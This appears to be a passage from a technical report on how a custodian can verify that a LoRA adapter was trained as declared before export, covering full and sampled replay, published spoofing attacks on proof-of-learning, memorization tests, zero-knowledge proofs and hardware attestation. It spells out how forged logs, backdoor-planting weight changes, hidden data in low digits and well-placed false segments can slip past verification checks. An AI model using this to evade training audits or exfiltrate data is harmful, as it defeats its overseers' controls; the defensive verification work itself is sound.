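To test checks on a model's answers, the researchers looked for the smallest change to the activations that would alter a prediction. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only about two or three significant decimal digits, such changes were often no larger than the errors of an honest recomputation, so no tolerance could reliably separate the two. Using 32-bit numbers made the honest errors 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller, and every successful attack could then be distinguished from them. The researchers recommend at least 32 bits for checking answers.

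The results for training were better. Even in bfloat16, planting a backdoor or forcing a wrong answer required changes to the weights that were orders of magnitude larger than the honest errors. Each attack was optimized for a single example, so an attack that has to work on many would probably need even larger changes.

This evidence doesn't apply to smuggling, because these attacks had to change the model's behaviour, and hiding data in the lowest digits doesn't require that.

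#### How the custodian's position differs

In AFTUNE, a customer who has never seen the weights suspects the cloud provider. The custodian holds the weights and suspects the person who supplied the data and settings, so its records can be much smaller. At the rate measured for Llama LoRA training, AFTUNE's records for the medical fine-tune's 60,000 training examples would take up about 3.4 terabytes, while the custodian's 50 checkpoints take up 25 gigabytes.

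Sampling is also a weaker deterrent when a custodian is checking a researcher's exports. Jin and colleagues argue that the risk of being caught will discourage a provider, because a single detection would permanently destroy its customers' trust. A researcher who needs only one successful export may be willing to take a 10 per cent risk. If she put one false segment in each of ten exports, the custodian would have a 65 per cent chance of catching at least one, but the first would still have a 90 per cent chance of getting out.

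### Choosing between a sample and the whole run

If an adapter is going to leave the enclave, the custodian should normally replay the whole run. Sampling a tenth of the medical fine-tune saves about an hour of GPU time, or roughly $3. Even for the trillion-parameter example, sampling would save only about $2,100 of the roughly $2,300 cost of a full rerun, a small amount compared with the value of the model.

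If the replays of all the segments match their recorded checkpoints bit for bit, the last replay produces the same file that a continuous rerun would have, and the custodian can release that copy. The segments can also run in parallel, so ten GPUs could each take five segments of the medical fine-tune and finish in about 7 minutes.

The custodian should give each whole segment to one GPU, because checking steps individually can repeat a lot of work. When Xia and colleagues checked every step of a 100-step run separately, their software returned to an earlier checkpoint for each one and replayed 395 steps in total. Checking a sample of single steps can be slow for the same reason. In another of their tests, an audit of ten steps found a false entry at the eighth one after 145 seconds, which was 40 per cent of the original training time.

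Replaying only a sample makes sense when the adapter stays in the enclave and only test scores leave. The main concern then is whether the training took place as described, and a handful of replays gives good evidence of that. A sample is also useful as the first stage of a full replay. Five random segments will expose a largely fabricated run within minutes, and if they pass, the custodian can replay the other 45.

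The third situation is a shortage of hardware. If the custodian has hardware for only a tenth of the replays, it could replay a tenth of every run or all of one run in ten. Either way, the chance of catching a single false segment is 10 per cent. But if half of a run is false, sampling every run catches the fraud 97.5 per cent of the time, while replaying whole runs catches it only 10 per cent of the time. Sampling every run is therefore the better use of limited hardware, though allowing fewer exports and checking each one fully is better still.

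When the custodian does sample, it should always replay:

- the first segment, which connects the run to the issued seed and the base model
- the last segment, which produces the exported file
- any segment with a restart, a skipped step or another irregularity in the log
- the segment with the largest update in each pass through the data
- several segments drawn at random from the rest

Replaying the last segment is especially worthwhile because otherwise the researcher could overwrite the adapter with her data just before export, and no later training would disturb that data.

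These fixed choices still don't reliably catch a single false segment, because a researcher who knows the rules will put it elsewhere. In the medical fine-tune, the first segment, the last and the three largest updates take up five replays. If the custodian draws five more from the remaining 45, it has an 11 per cent chance of catching one false segment there. Drawing all ten at random would have given a 20 per cent chance. The fixed choices ensure that the most convenient segments to falsify are checked, but leave fewer replays for the others.

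If an adapter does leave the enclave after the custodian has replayed only a sample of its training run, the custodian's signed statement should give the number of segments replayed and the chance that replaying them would have caught a single false segment.

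## What published spoofing attacks show about these checks

The first successful attack on proof-of-learning appeared in the same year as the method. In *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) forged training logs for small image classifiers. The logs passed Jia and colleagues' check and took less compute to produce than training would have. A year later, Fang and colleagues did the same with almost no compute.

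Both attacks assume a verifier who accepts a log written by the person making the claim and who allows for numerical error. A custodian is in a much stronger position if its own software writes the log and it requires matching hashes. The attacks still show which rules the custodian can't relax when time or hardware is short.

### Three assumptions behind a replay check

Fang and colleagues trace the weaknesses to three assumptions in the original scheme:

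- Replaying an honest step reproduces the recorded weights with a small error, and the verifier knows how large that error can be.
- A few segments can stand for the whole run.
- Nobody can produce a valid log for an existing model for less than it costs to train one.

Attackers have broken the first two. The third has survived every published attempt, but nobody has proved it.

### When the tolerance is too loose

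Zhang and colleagues forged logs for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the larger ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 (similar images in 100 categories), and a classifier trained on ten ImageNet categories. Most of the forged logs had smaller reproduction errors than genuine ones. They also took less time to make, even when the forger used the slowest of four GPU types and the honest trainer used the fastest.

On CIFAR-10, one version of the attack worked only with a log of 1,000 to 4,000 steps, compared with 78,000 steps for honest training. Shorter logs failed on one of the four distance measures, and longer ones took more time to produce than honest training. On CIFAR-100, the range was 1,300 to 1,700 steps. An earlier version of the attack failed altogether. After running for about as long as honest training, it still had an error of 0.28 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.033 for an honest log.

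Fang and colleagues dispute how much Zhang and colleagues' attack proved. It succeeded with a checkpoint every 100 steps and, on CIFAR-100, a tolerance of 0.1, but failed when Fang and colleagues cut both the checkpoint interval and the tolerance by a factor of ten. They argue that the verifier should choose these settings and could have blocked the attack by asking for more frequent checkpoints. This criticism is only partly fair, because Zhang and colleagues' check was already stricter than Jia and colleagues' baseline of one checkpoint per pass through the data, which is every 390 steps in these experiments.

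Fang and colleagues then produced forgeries that don't depend on the checkpoint interval, so saving checkpoints more often is not enough to prevent forgery. Under a fixed tolerance, their logs passed even when the verifier replayed every segment, and the attack took less than a fortieth of the computation of the earlier one. The relative tolerance, which shrinks as the update gets smaller, rejected both kinds of forgery. To test whether it would also reject honest runs with small updates, they trained a model with a learning rate 100 times smaller than usual, and all five runs passed.

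Fang and colleagues prove that for any share of forgeries a verifier will accept, there is a largest tolerance it can use. On noisy hardware, the smallest tolerance that accepts enough honest runs may be larger than that, in which case no tolerance meets both requirements.

These attacks do not affect a custodian that requires matching hashes, even though its 75-step segments are nearly as long as those in the first attack.

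### Data the verifier has never seen

The attack by Zhang and colleagues also works only if the forger can alter the training data after seeing the final weights. They concede that a verifier who already knows the dataset can easily block the attack by checking that the data is unchanged.

They defend the assumption with the example of two hospitals that share patient data. One hospital trains a good model, and the other claims to have trained it. A court that has never seen the data can't tell which hospital's version of it is the original. The court could check whether one dataset is a doctored copy of the other, but the attack also worked when the forger and the honest trainer used separate halves of CIFAR-10.

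A custodian has the data and its hash before training starts, so this attack fails. Fang and colleagues recommend that trainers commit to their data, which forces a forger to create all of it before submitting the log. But a hash that arrives with a finished log only shows that the data existed by then, and the forger may have made the data to fit the log.

Hashing the data would not have stopped Fang and colleagues' own forgeries, because they work with any data. The custodian also needs the registered settings and a strict comparison of weights.

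The failed version of the first attack tried to design data that would push a model towards chosen weights in a single step, and Fang and colleagues couldn't make this work either. They point out that a CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 numbers, while an update to ResNet-20 contains 270,000, so one image can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible updates. The comparison is less convincing for a full batch, since 128 images contain about 393,000 numbers. It is stronger for text, because a batch of 16 medical questions and answers has about 13,000 tokens, while the researcher's adapter has 42 million parameters. She also can't adjust a token slightly, as she could a pixel.

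### Letting a few segments stand for the run

Fang and colleagues tested their second attack against a verifier who replayed the five largest updates in each epoch. Every forged log passed, although most of its updates were invalid.

A subset of updates is representative if it always contains at least one invalid update whenever the run contains any. Checking such a subset would detect an invalid run as reliably as checking every update. The largest updates are not representative, because someone who knows they will be checked can make all of them valid. A working selection rule would have to account for how updates depend on each other, so that checking one gives information about the rest. Finding such a rule is an open problem.

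The complete run is the only subset known to qualify, so a cleverer way of choosing segments is no reason for the custodian to give up full replay.

### Whether a forgery has to cost as much as training

The third assumption has held up better. Fang and colleagues trained the same classifiers repeatedly, changing only the random initialization and the order of the data. The distance between the final weights of two ResNet-20 models was 71.5 on average, more than the length of either weight vector (about 55.5). A thief who retrains a stolen model from scratch will therefore almost certainly get weights far from the original's.

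Another attempted attack was to steer training towards a known model. None of the training images produced an update that brought the weights closer to the target, whether training began from fresh weights or from a model already trained for 200 passes. Designing new data didn't work either, because reducing the distance to the target tended to increase the ordinary training loss. When the forger could also manipulate the optimizer, the weights moved steadily closer to the target but were still far away after as much computation as honest training.

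Fang and colleagues believe that no low-compute method of this kind currently exists. They acknowledge that their experiments can't rule one out and that a proof would require answers to open questions about how neural networks learn.

These results are only mildly reassuring for a custodian, which needs a guarantee that doesn't depend on the forger's budget.

### Proving which data produced a model

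Choi and colleagues set out to provide that kind of guarantee for a problem they call proof-of-training-data. A trainer presents final weights W\*, a dataset D and a transcript, and the verifier decides whether training on D produced W\*. With high probability, the verifier should accept an honest trainer and reject anyone who declares a different dataset, even if they use far more computation than the original run, within feasible limits.

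This requires the transcript to be faithful, meaning that its checkpoints came from the declared training, and unique, meaning that the trainer can't find a second dataset that would produce the same weights under honest training.

#### Fixing the start and the order

For uniqueness, they derive the starting weights and the data order from a hash of the dataset. If a forger changes one bit of one example, the whole order changes. She also can't tailor an example to the weights at the step that uses it, because she has to finish the dataset before she can know which step that is or what the weights will be.

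She might instead try many seeds until honest training happens to end at the weights she wants. Choi and colleagues argue informally that this is hopeless. Reordering a network's hidden units gives different weights that compute the same function, so training could end in any of an enormous number of places. The argument doesn't cover every model. In linear regression, for example, training reaches the same solution from every starting point.

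They mention one gap only in a footnote. Someone could conceivably design data that pushes the weights in a chosen direction whatever the weights are at the time. In 2023 they knew of no method for doing this, but fixing the order of the data wouldn't prevent it.

#### The memorization test

To check faithfulness without repeating the training, they use the fact that a model does unusually well on examples it has just seen. For an example d and weights W, they define memorization as

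M(d, W) = average loss on validation data − loss on d

where the validation data is text held back from training. If the average validation loss is 3.2 and the loss on d is 2.9, then M is 0.3. The change from one checkpoint to the next is

ΔM(d, i) = M(d, Wᵢ) − M(d, Wᵢ₋₁)

If the trainer used d between these two checkpoints, ΔM should be high. To test the declared order, the verifier samples examples from a segment and counts how many have a ΔM above the median for all the training data. If the segment's data had nothing to do with the checkpoint, about half would be above the median, and a count of 65 or more out of 100 would occur by chance only about 0.2 per cent of the time.

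A second test estimates how much of the declared data the trainer may have skipped. The verifier finds the value of ΔM below which 10 per cent of validation examples fall, then calculates what share of the segment's examples fall below the same value. Skipped examples behave like validation data, so about 10 per cent of them should fall below it. If 2 per cent of the segment's examples do, the trainer skipped at most about 2/10 of the segment, or 20 per cent. A high result doesn't prove that anyone skipped data, but the verifier can use it to choose which segments to replay.

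#### What the experiments found

Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2 with 124 million parameters on 8.8 billion tokens of web text, saving 18 checkpoints. They also used published checkpoints of three Pythia language models, with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, whose exact data order is public. On average, a model's memorization of a data segment peaked at the first checkpoint after training on that segment, then faded. The pattern was clearer in larger models and weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low. In GPT-2, the pattern persisted through a second pass over the same data.

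They then simulated four kinds of false transcript:

| What the trainer did | Memorization tests | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Joined two separate runs | Memory of earlier data stopped abruptly at the join | Large jump in the weights |
| Invented checkpoints between two real ones | The usual peaks were missing | The validation loss looked normal |
| Added undeclared data to one segment | Found nothing | Unusually large update, and replay gave different weights |
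| Skipped some of the declared data | Flagged even small omissions in GPT-2 | Replay can confirm it |

The undeclared data was either 50 per cent extra web text or 5 per cent extra code. The memorization tests can't detect this data because the verifier doesn't have the added examples. The estimate of skipped data was also unreliable for the smallest Pythia model.

#### The cost, and what the tests miss

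Checking 1 per cent of the data cost about 1.3 per cent as much as training. For each segment, the verifier computes four sets of losses, and calculating a loss takes about a third of the work of a training step:

4 × 0.01 × 1/3 = 0.013

Replaying suspicious segments takes extra compute. The full protocol runs the tests that need little compute on every segment, then replays the segments that fail and some chosen at random.

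The saving would be smaller for the medical fine-tune. LoRA training skips part of the backward pass, so calculating a loss takes about half the work of a training step. Sampling 1 per cent of a segment would also give the custodian only 12 examples, and at least nine of them would have a ΔM above the median by chance 7 per cent of the time. Sampling 10 per cent would give 120 examples per segment and take about 13 minutes for the whole run, against 67 minutes for a full replay.

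Choi and colleagues rule out repeating the whole run because a government would need as much computing power as all the developers it audits. A custodian of small adapters doesn't have this problem, so it has little reason to accept the protocol's gaps, which include small amounts of undeclared data, small changes to the weights, and reinforcement learning. The memorization test is more useful when replay is impossible, for instance because the original GPUs are gone and the available ones are too noisy.

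### Logs that only look honest

Some schemes look only for statistical signs of honest training in the checkpoints, without replaying training or examining the data. Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*, broke one that measures six such properties. Their forged log matched an honest one on five. On the sixth, the largest distance between consecutive checkpoints, honest training should score lower, but the honest log scored 0.021 and the forgery 0.019. Nguyen and colleagues' detectors failed in a similar way on fabricated runs, so a custodian shouldn't approve an export on statistics alone.

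Chang and colleagues propose a replacement in which the verifier constructs artificial data that would move the model along roughly the same path as the checkpoints. If the log is genuine, this data should resemble the real training data, and new models trained on it should do well on a test. The verifier accepts the log whose data produces the most accurate models.

They tried this with three image classifiers on two datasets. With the largest artificial datasets, the honest log did better in all six combinations, producing models 7 to 41 per cent more accurate than those from the best forgery. With smaller artificial datasets, a forgery often did better. They left language models to future work.

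The method wouldn't help a custodian much even if it worked for language models, because it picks the best of several competing logs and a researcher submits only one. It also assumes the forger wants to use less compute than training takes.

One of their results does support a rule that the enclave accept only training losses on the custodian's approved list. In five of the six combinations, the hardest forgery to detect used a training loss that referred to the target model. Chang and colleagues treat the training code as a black box because they think reimplementing every trainer's algorithm would be too much work for a verifier, but the custodian can read the code and check which loss it uses.

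### Tests on language-model fine-tunes

More recent work covers language models, but most of the evidence comes from people testing their own defences against attacks they chose. *OVIG* describes tests on four models, including the 4-billion-parameter language model Qwen3-4B. In each test, a dishonest provider altered 200 of 1,000 training intervals. When the provider substituted an outdated gradient for the correct one, the check caught every altered interval and rejected no honest ones. The resulting errors were several orders of magnitude above the tolerance. This is good evidence that the check can catch a provider who skips work, but not that it can catch hidden data, which requires far smaller changes.

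Xia and colleagues group the possible attacks on an outsourced fine-tune into seven families, though they didn't demonstrate all of them in live runs. They exclude harmful data registered before training and assume that the provider and the auditor don't collude.

Testing the finished model's behaviour is a weaker check. Jin and colleagues describe vTune, a scheme in which the client plants hidden triggers in the training data and later tests whether the model responds to them. They point out that it catches only a provider who skipped the fine-tuning completely. In the enclave, it would show that the researcher had trained on the declared data, but it would not rule out that she had also trained on other data.

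### Which weaknesses remain in an enclave

The table assumes that the custodian holds the data before training, draws the seed, registers the settings, records the run and owns the hardware.

| Weakness | Does it remain? | Rule that closes it |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed tolerance accepts forged updates | Only if the custodian uses a tolerance | Require equal hashes. On different hardware, use a relative tolerance and release the custodian's copy |
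| The forger chooses the checkpoint interval | No | The custodian sets it before the run |
| The forger alters the data to fit the weights | No | Hash the data before drawing the seed |
| The forger picks convenient starting weights | No | Create A and B from the custodian's seed |
| The log gives a false learning rate | No | Use the registered schedule in the replay |
| The forger steers the verifier towards valid segments | Yes, if the custodian replays only the largest updates | Replay every segment |
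| A few segments contain undeclared data | Yes, if the custodian samples or relies on memorization tests | Replay every segment |
| A fabricated log has normal statistics | Yes, if the custodian relies on statistics | Re-execute the training |
| The forger is willing to spend more than training costs | Yes, if security depends on cost | Require the declared run to reproduce the file |
| The registered loss contains a hidden target | Yes | Accept only approved losses and review the code |
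| The registered data is itself harmful | Yes | No replay rule closes this. The custodian has to review the data and limit what the adapter can reveal |

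## Cryptographic proofs and hardware attestation instead of replay

The custodian can check an adapter by re-deriving it, but everyone else has to trust the custodian's signature. A hospital that wants to use the medical adapter can't repeat the training without the confidential base model, and neither can a funder or regulator who needs to know where the adapter came from. Some custodians would also rather not ask others to trust them, especially if an adapter demonstrates a flaw in their own model.

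It helps to have an independent auditor repeat the run inside the enclave, but outsiders then have to trust the auditor. They could instead rely on a zero-knowledge proof, which can be checked mathematically, or on hardware attestation, which uses a signature from a chip. With either method, the custodian, who has been the verifier so far, becomes the prover.

### How to prove one training step

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the private inputs behind it. Here the statement is that one LoRA training step turns one adapter into the next, using a base model and a batch of data that match published commitments. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) calls adapters the natural starting point for proofs of training because the large base model stays fixed. The proof still has to cover the base model's arithmetic, since every gradient passes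 through the base model.

*VeriLoRA*, which Liao, Wang and colleagues presented at a security conference in February 2026, proves such steps. The prover first turns each weight matrix into a polynomial and commits to it. The prover can later reveal the polynomial's value at a single point and show that it agrees with the commitment. This lets the verifier query the hidden weights, which would be inconvenient with an ordinary hash.

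The arithmetic then has to be done in a finite field, where whole numbers wrap around at a large prime p. To represent decimals, the program multiplies them by a fixed scale and rounds. With a scale of 2¹⁴, for example, 0.3 becomes 4,915. Additions in the field are exact, so their order doesn't matter.

Most of the work is matrix multiplication, in which each output is a sum of products:

C(u, v) = Σ_w A(u, w) B(w, v)

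A verifier who recomputed all these sums would be repeating the training. The sumcheck protocol avoids this. If the sum has 4,096 terms, 12 binary digits are enough to number them, and the protocol removes one digit per round:

1. The prover sends a short polynomial that describes how the sum depends on the next digit.
2. The verifier checks that the polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to the previous claim.
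3. The verifier replaces the digit with a random element of the field, and the polynomial's value there becomes the new claim.

After 12 rounds only one product is left, and the prover opens the commitments to A and B at that point. A prover who starts with a false total must send a false polynomial in some round. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so the chance that a false polynomial passes a round is at most d/p. VeriLoRA's p is about 2²⁵⁴, which makes this chance negligible.

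Additions and multiplications can't directly express functions such as the exponential in attention. For these the prover shows that every input and output appear together as a row of a public table. The verifier picks a random α, and the prover packs each pair (x, y) into one number, s = x + αy. Packing the table's rows in the same way gives the numbers t. The verifier then picks a random β, and the prover shows that

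Σᵢ 1/(β + sᵢ) = Σⱼ mⱼ/(β + tⱼ)

where mⱼ is the number of times row j occurs. A pair that isn't in the table adds a term on the left that nothing on the right matches, so the two sides will almost certainly differ.

VeriLoRA's tables have 65,536 rows, too few for the range of numbers in attention, so it splits each number into five digits. It looks up each digit's exponential and multiplies the results, which works because eᵃ⁺ᵇ = eᵃeᵇ.

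The proofs must also show that each operation's input is the committed output of the previous one, and that each training step starts with the adapter the previous step produced. Otherwise, a prover could combine pieces of different runs. The prover can derive the verifier's random choices by hashing all the messages so far, so anyone can check the finished proof later without talking to the prover, as a hospital or regulator would need to.

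### What the two fine-tuning systems achieved

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a more complete system. It commits to the dataset, derives each batch from a public seed, proves AdamW updates and folds the proofs of all steps into one.

| | VeriLoRA | Verifiable Fine-Tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Six models with 3 to 13 billion parameters | Not named |
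| Matrices with adapters | One attention matrix per layer | Attention and feed-forward matrices |
| Optimizer | Plain gradient descent | AdamW |
| Examples per step | 1 | 64 |
| Hardware | One A100 GPU | Server with up to four 80 GB GPUs |
| Time to prove one step | 122 to 249 seconds | 16.8 seconds at rank 8, 31.2 at rank 16 |
| Size | 136 to 233 MB of commitments | 4.1 MB for the whole run |
| Time to verify | 1.9 to 3.7 seconds per step | 0.18 seconds for the whole run |

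For VeriLoRA's 3-billion-parameter model, an ordinary training step took 0.89 seconds and the proof took 122 seconds, about 137 times as long. Liao and colleagues describe the slowdown as roughly three orders of magnitude, but their figures give a factor of about 310 even when the 156 seconds for generating the commitments are included.

The medical fine-tune processes 60,000 examples over its three passes. If each took as long to prove as in VeriLoRA's tests, proving the whole run would take 2,000 to 4,200 GPU-hours, compared with 1.1 for a rerun. VeriLoRA also produces separate proofs for every step, and checking 60,000 of them would take 31 to 62 hours, far longer than the training. Larger batches might reduce both figures, but AdamW and adapters on more matrices would increase them.

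VeriLoRA's gradient formula also needs checking, because the printed version of the backward pass has no term for the residual connection. In the model Liao and colleagues describe, this connection adds each layer's input directly to its output, so it should contribute its own term to the gradient. The released code may handle this correctly, but if it doesn't, a valid proof would certify a calculation that no ordinary training program performs.

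The proving times for Verifiable Fine-Tuning look much shorter. At 31.2 seconds per step, the medical fine-tune's 3,750 steps would take 32.5 hours to prove on the test server. If each step really covered 64 examples, the system spent about half a second per example, while VeriLoRA needed at least two minutes. Without the name of the base model, nobody can tell how much of this gap comes from a better method and how much from a smaller model. The step counts also don't quite match the size of the training data. Akgül and colleagues report results for a pass of 10,000 steps, but their larger training set has 200,000 examples, which is only 3,125 batches of 64. These times are too uncertain for a custodian to plan around until someone has reproduced them on a named model.

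The custodian should generate the proof itself, whichever system it uses. Zero-knowledge proofs use random numbers to conceal their inputs, and a researcher who chose those numbers could use them to smuggle data out of the enclave. VeriLoRA's commitments alone can be larger than the adapter.

### Fixed-point arithmetic changes the run

GPUs train with floating-point numbers, but these proofs use fixed-point arithmetic, which represents numbers as integers with a fixed scale. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) argues that existing systems therefore prove a different computation from the one the GPU performed.

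The custodian then has two options. One is to release the adapter that the fixed-point calculation produced, but the researcher would then receive a file she hasn't tested. The loss in quality may be small. Akgül and colleagues found that perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose by 2 to 3 per cent.

The other option is a proof that accepts any result close enough to the fixed-point one, and this brings back the problems of a tolerance. Akgül and colleagues allow each number to deviate by

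τ = δ + ε

where δ is the permitted error in the attention calculation, 0.003 by default, and ε is the rounding error from fixed-point arithmetic. AdamW typically moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate in one step. At a learning rate of 0.0002, a tolerance of 0.003 would be 15 times the size of an ordinary update. If the limit applies directly to the weights, as the description suggests, the proof would accept almost any update of normal size, including one from undeclared data.

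The resolution is also coarse. With 14 binary digits after the point, the smallest positive number is about 0.00006. AdamW's constant for preventing division by zero is 0.00000001 in these experiments, so it would round to zero. A working implementation presumably uses finer scales in some places, but the custodian would have to know where before relying on the proof.

### Proofs and tests that don't cover training

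ZKLoRA is easy to confuse with VeriLoRA, partly because an earlier version of the VeriLoRA paper was titled *zkLoRA* (2025). According to Liao and colleagues, ZKLoRA proves that someone applied a private adapter correctly when running a model. A customer could use it to check that a service used the adapter it advertised. The proof doesn't cover how the adapter was made, so a file full of smuggled data could pass as long as the service applied it correctly.

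*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses "proof of training" to mean a proof about test results. The trainer commits to a finished model, an auditor then chooses some text, and the trainer proves the model's loss on that text. Because the commitment comes first, the trainer can't adjust the model to suit the test. The proof doesn't cover gradients or the optimizer, so the computation it requires doesn't depend on the length of training. In tests of individual operations, proving the main ones took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, and verification took less than half a second. A regulator could use such a proof to confirm that an adapter performs as claimed on a confidential base model, but would learn nothing about the adapter's training data.

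vTune, the test for planted training examples, needs no cryptographic proof, so a funder who supplies the data could use it by querying the finished model. If each planted answer is a random four-digit code, a model that never saw the examples would guess three codes correctly about once in a trillion attempts. A pass is therefore excellent evidence that the trainer used the planted examples.

Testing whether the model knows planted codes shows little more than that some fine-tuning took place, because the model would still know them if the trainer had stopped early, changed the learning rate or overwritten the adapter's lowest digits afterwards. The codes also remain in the adapter, which may be unwelcome in a medical tool.

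### The proposal for frontier training

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose proving the floating-point arithmetic that the GPU actually performs. They split each number into its sign, exponent and digits, and use integer constraints to check that every multiplication and addition followed the rounding rules. They estimate about 90 constraints for each multiply-add. Proving every multiply-add in a large model would be impractical, so the proof covers only a sample.

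The trainer commits to the data, starting weights and training procedure in advance. During the run, its GPUs hash six sets of intermediate results per layer, and a separate device hashes the traffic between machines. An auditor later picks a step and some random entries in its matrices. The trainer reruns that step and proves that the chosen entries are correct and match the earlier hashes. With 4,605 entries per matrix, the chance of missing an error that affects at least 1 per cent of them is

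0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵ ≈ 10⁻²⁰

The title says that verification "is possible", but the system doesn't exist yet, and most of the figures are estimates.

| Figure | Status |
|---|---|
| Deterministic training adds 1.6% to the running time at 2,048 tokens and 8.2% at 8,192 | Measured on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with eight H100s |
| Some deterministic settings cut the bandwidth between GPUs in one machine by 64% to 89% | Measured |
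| Hashing intermediate results adds 0.5% to 1.5% | Estimated, assuming faster software than the version they tried |
| Each multiply-add needs about 90 constraints | Estimated, with a range of 50 to 150 |
| One GPU proves about a million constraints per second | Assumed, and possibly optimistic |
| Proving one full step of a 405-billion-parameter model takes 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs and costs about $14,000 | Calculated from the two rows above |
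| Proofs for a $100 million training run cost about $326,000 | Calculated |
| A proof of concept is feasible in about 36 months | Forecast |

The measurements show that the overhead of deterministic training is acceptable, at least for one way of dividing the work among GPUs, but they don't test the proofs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues state that nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of a language model's full backward pass in native floating-point arithmetic. Their first target is a transformer with a million parameters. They call this the riskiest part of their plan and acknowledge that failure would force them to redesign the protocol.

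The design also addresses a different problem. It covers the initial training of dense models, and its main intended use is enforcing limits on computing power. Sampling can catch the large amount of undeclared work needed to exceed such a limit, but it will usually miss hidden data. In the 405-billion-parameter example, one matrix has 33.5 million output entries. If one entry is altered, a sample of 4,605 has only a 0.014 per cent chance of including it.

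Proving every gradient entry would close this gap but require an impractical amount of computation. In one step of the medical fine-tune, each of the adapter's 42 million gradient entries is a sum over roughly 13,000 tokens. At 90 constraints per multiply-add and a million constraints per second, proving those sums alone would take about 14,000 GPU-hours for each of the run's 3,750 steps.

### How attestation works

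Attestation relies on a TEE to run the training and sign a statement about it. No one has to repeat the run or convert it to fixed-point numbers. For an adapter, the procedure could be:

1. The custodian publishes the training program's source code, so that anyone can build the program and compute its hash.
2. The hardware hashes the program as it loads. This hash is the measurement.
3. The program hashes the base model, data, settings and seed, trains the adapter, and hashes the result.
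4. The hardware signs a report that contains the measurement and the program's own hashes.
5. The recipient verifies the signature, compares the measurement with their own build, and checks that the adapter they received has the hash in the report.

Hardware attestation covers only the software measured at launch. Everything in step 3 depends on that software, so the recipient, or someone they trust, has to read its source code. If the program loads a training script written by the researcher, it must hash the script as well. A TEE can establish which data a trainer used if the measured program hashes the data and trains on exactly what it hashed, though Akgül and colleagues argue that a TEE alone can't. A badly written program could hash one file and train on another.

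Large models need GPUs, so the protected area has to extend beyond the processor. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a setup with Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs. Intel's technology encrypts a virtual machine's memory, and Nvidia's encrypts the links between the processor and the GPUs and among the GPUs. The recipient checks a signed report from each company's hardware.

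#### What it costs

Asad and Grunseid ran the same jobs with and without protection on a server with eight B200 GPUs. Training on all eight took 10 to 13 per cent longer with protection on, entirely because of the encrypted traffic between GPUs. Generating text took only 1 to 3 per cent longer with well-chosen settings, but 30 to 40 per cent longer with some standard ones. Protection had almost no effect on the GPUs' own calculations. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in low figures, but they also report the slow configurations in detail.

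Training an adapter on one GPU avoids the encrypted traffic between GPUs, but still takes about 12 extra microseconds each time the processor sends the GPU a new operation. If a training step needs 5,000 operations, that adds at most 0.06 seconds to the medical fine-tune's 1.1 seconds per step. Even a 13 per cent slowdown would add less than 9 minutes to the whole run. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure the time needed for attestation or for starting the protected machine, but these happen once per job.

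An honest run inside a TEE could also end with different weights from a run outside it, because the two may use different kernels. Nvidia restricts precise timing in the protected mode to prevent leaks, and Asad and Grunseid warn that software can no longer reliably choose the fastest kernel by timing the alternatives. Some kernels that combine results from several GPUs don't work at all in this mode, so programs fall back on others. If the custodian wants to compare hashes, both runs should use the same mode and a fixed choice of kernels.

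#### Trusting the chip maker

To rely on an attestation report, the recipient has to trust that Intel and Nvidia designed the protection correctly, keep their signing keys safe and wouldn't certify a false report under government pressure. An attacker who extracted a valid key from a chip could sign a report for a run that never happened. Here the suspect is the custodian, which has the machines in its own building and can tamper with them for as long as it likes. Asad and Grunseid assumed the protection was secure and measured only the speed.

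Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider this dependence on a few companies a serious weakness for international agreements. A government may not accept assurances from a chip maker in a rival country. The researchers expect purpose-built verification chips to take six to ten years to reach regulators. A hospital deciding whether to use a medical adapter has less reason to worry, since it probably trusts the same companies' hardware with its patient records.

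An outsider can't tell from a proof or an attestation report what the hashed inputs contain. The custodian could name any file as its base model, so it should publish the real model's hash before anyone trains on that model, and use the same hash when attesting to the model's public test results. Someone the recipient trusts also has to review the data and the loss.

### Choosing a method

For its own export decision, the custodian gains little from cryptographic proofs or hardware attestation, because it can rerun the training and inspect everything directly. If outsiders also need evidence, the best option today is to run the submitted job once inside a TEE and publish the signed report with the adapter. This adds little overhead to an ordinary run, and the custodian still releases a copy that its own software produced. If the recipient doesn't trust the chip makers, an auditor whom both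 sides accept should repeat the run inside the enclave. Zero-knowledge proofs would be better than both options because the recipient wouldn't have to trust any company or auditor, but they are still a research project and don't yet work at this scale.

The table uses the medical fine-tune as its example. The range for proofs comes from VeriLoRA's times per example.

| Method | Compute | Whom or what an outsider has to trust | What an outsider can verify |
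|---|---|---|---|
| Re-derivation by the custodian | 1.1 GPU-hours | The custodian | That the custodian signed for this file |
| Re-derivation by an auditor | 1.1 GPU-hours, plus access to the enclave | The auditor | That the auditor signed for this file |
| Spot check of 5 segments in 50, a form of the selective replay that Xia and colleagues study | 0.1 GPU-hours | The custodian, and that the unchecked segments were honest | Which segments the custodian says matched |
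| Zero-knowledge proof | About 2,000 to 4,200 GPU-hours | The cryptography and the code that defines the proof | That fixed-point training on the committed inputs produced this file |
| Attestation | 1.1 to 1.3 GPU-hours | The chip makers and the published training program | That the measured program reported these input hashes and produced this file |

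## What a verified adapter can still leak

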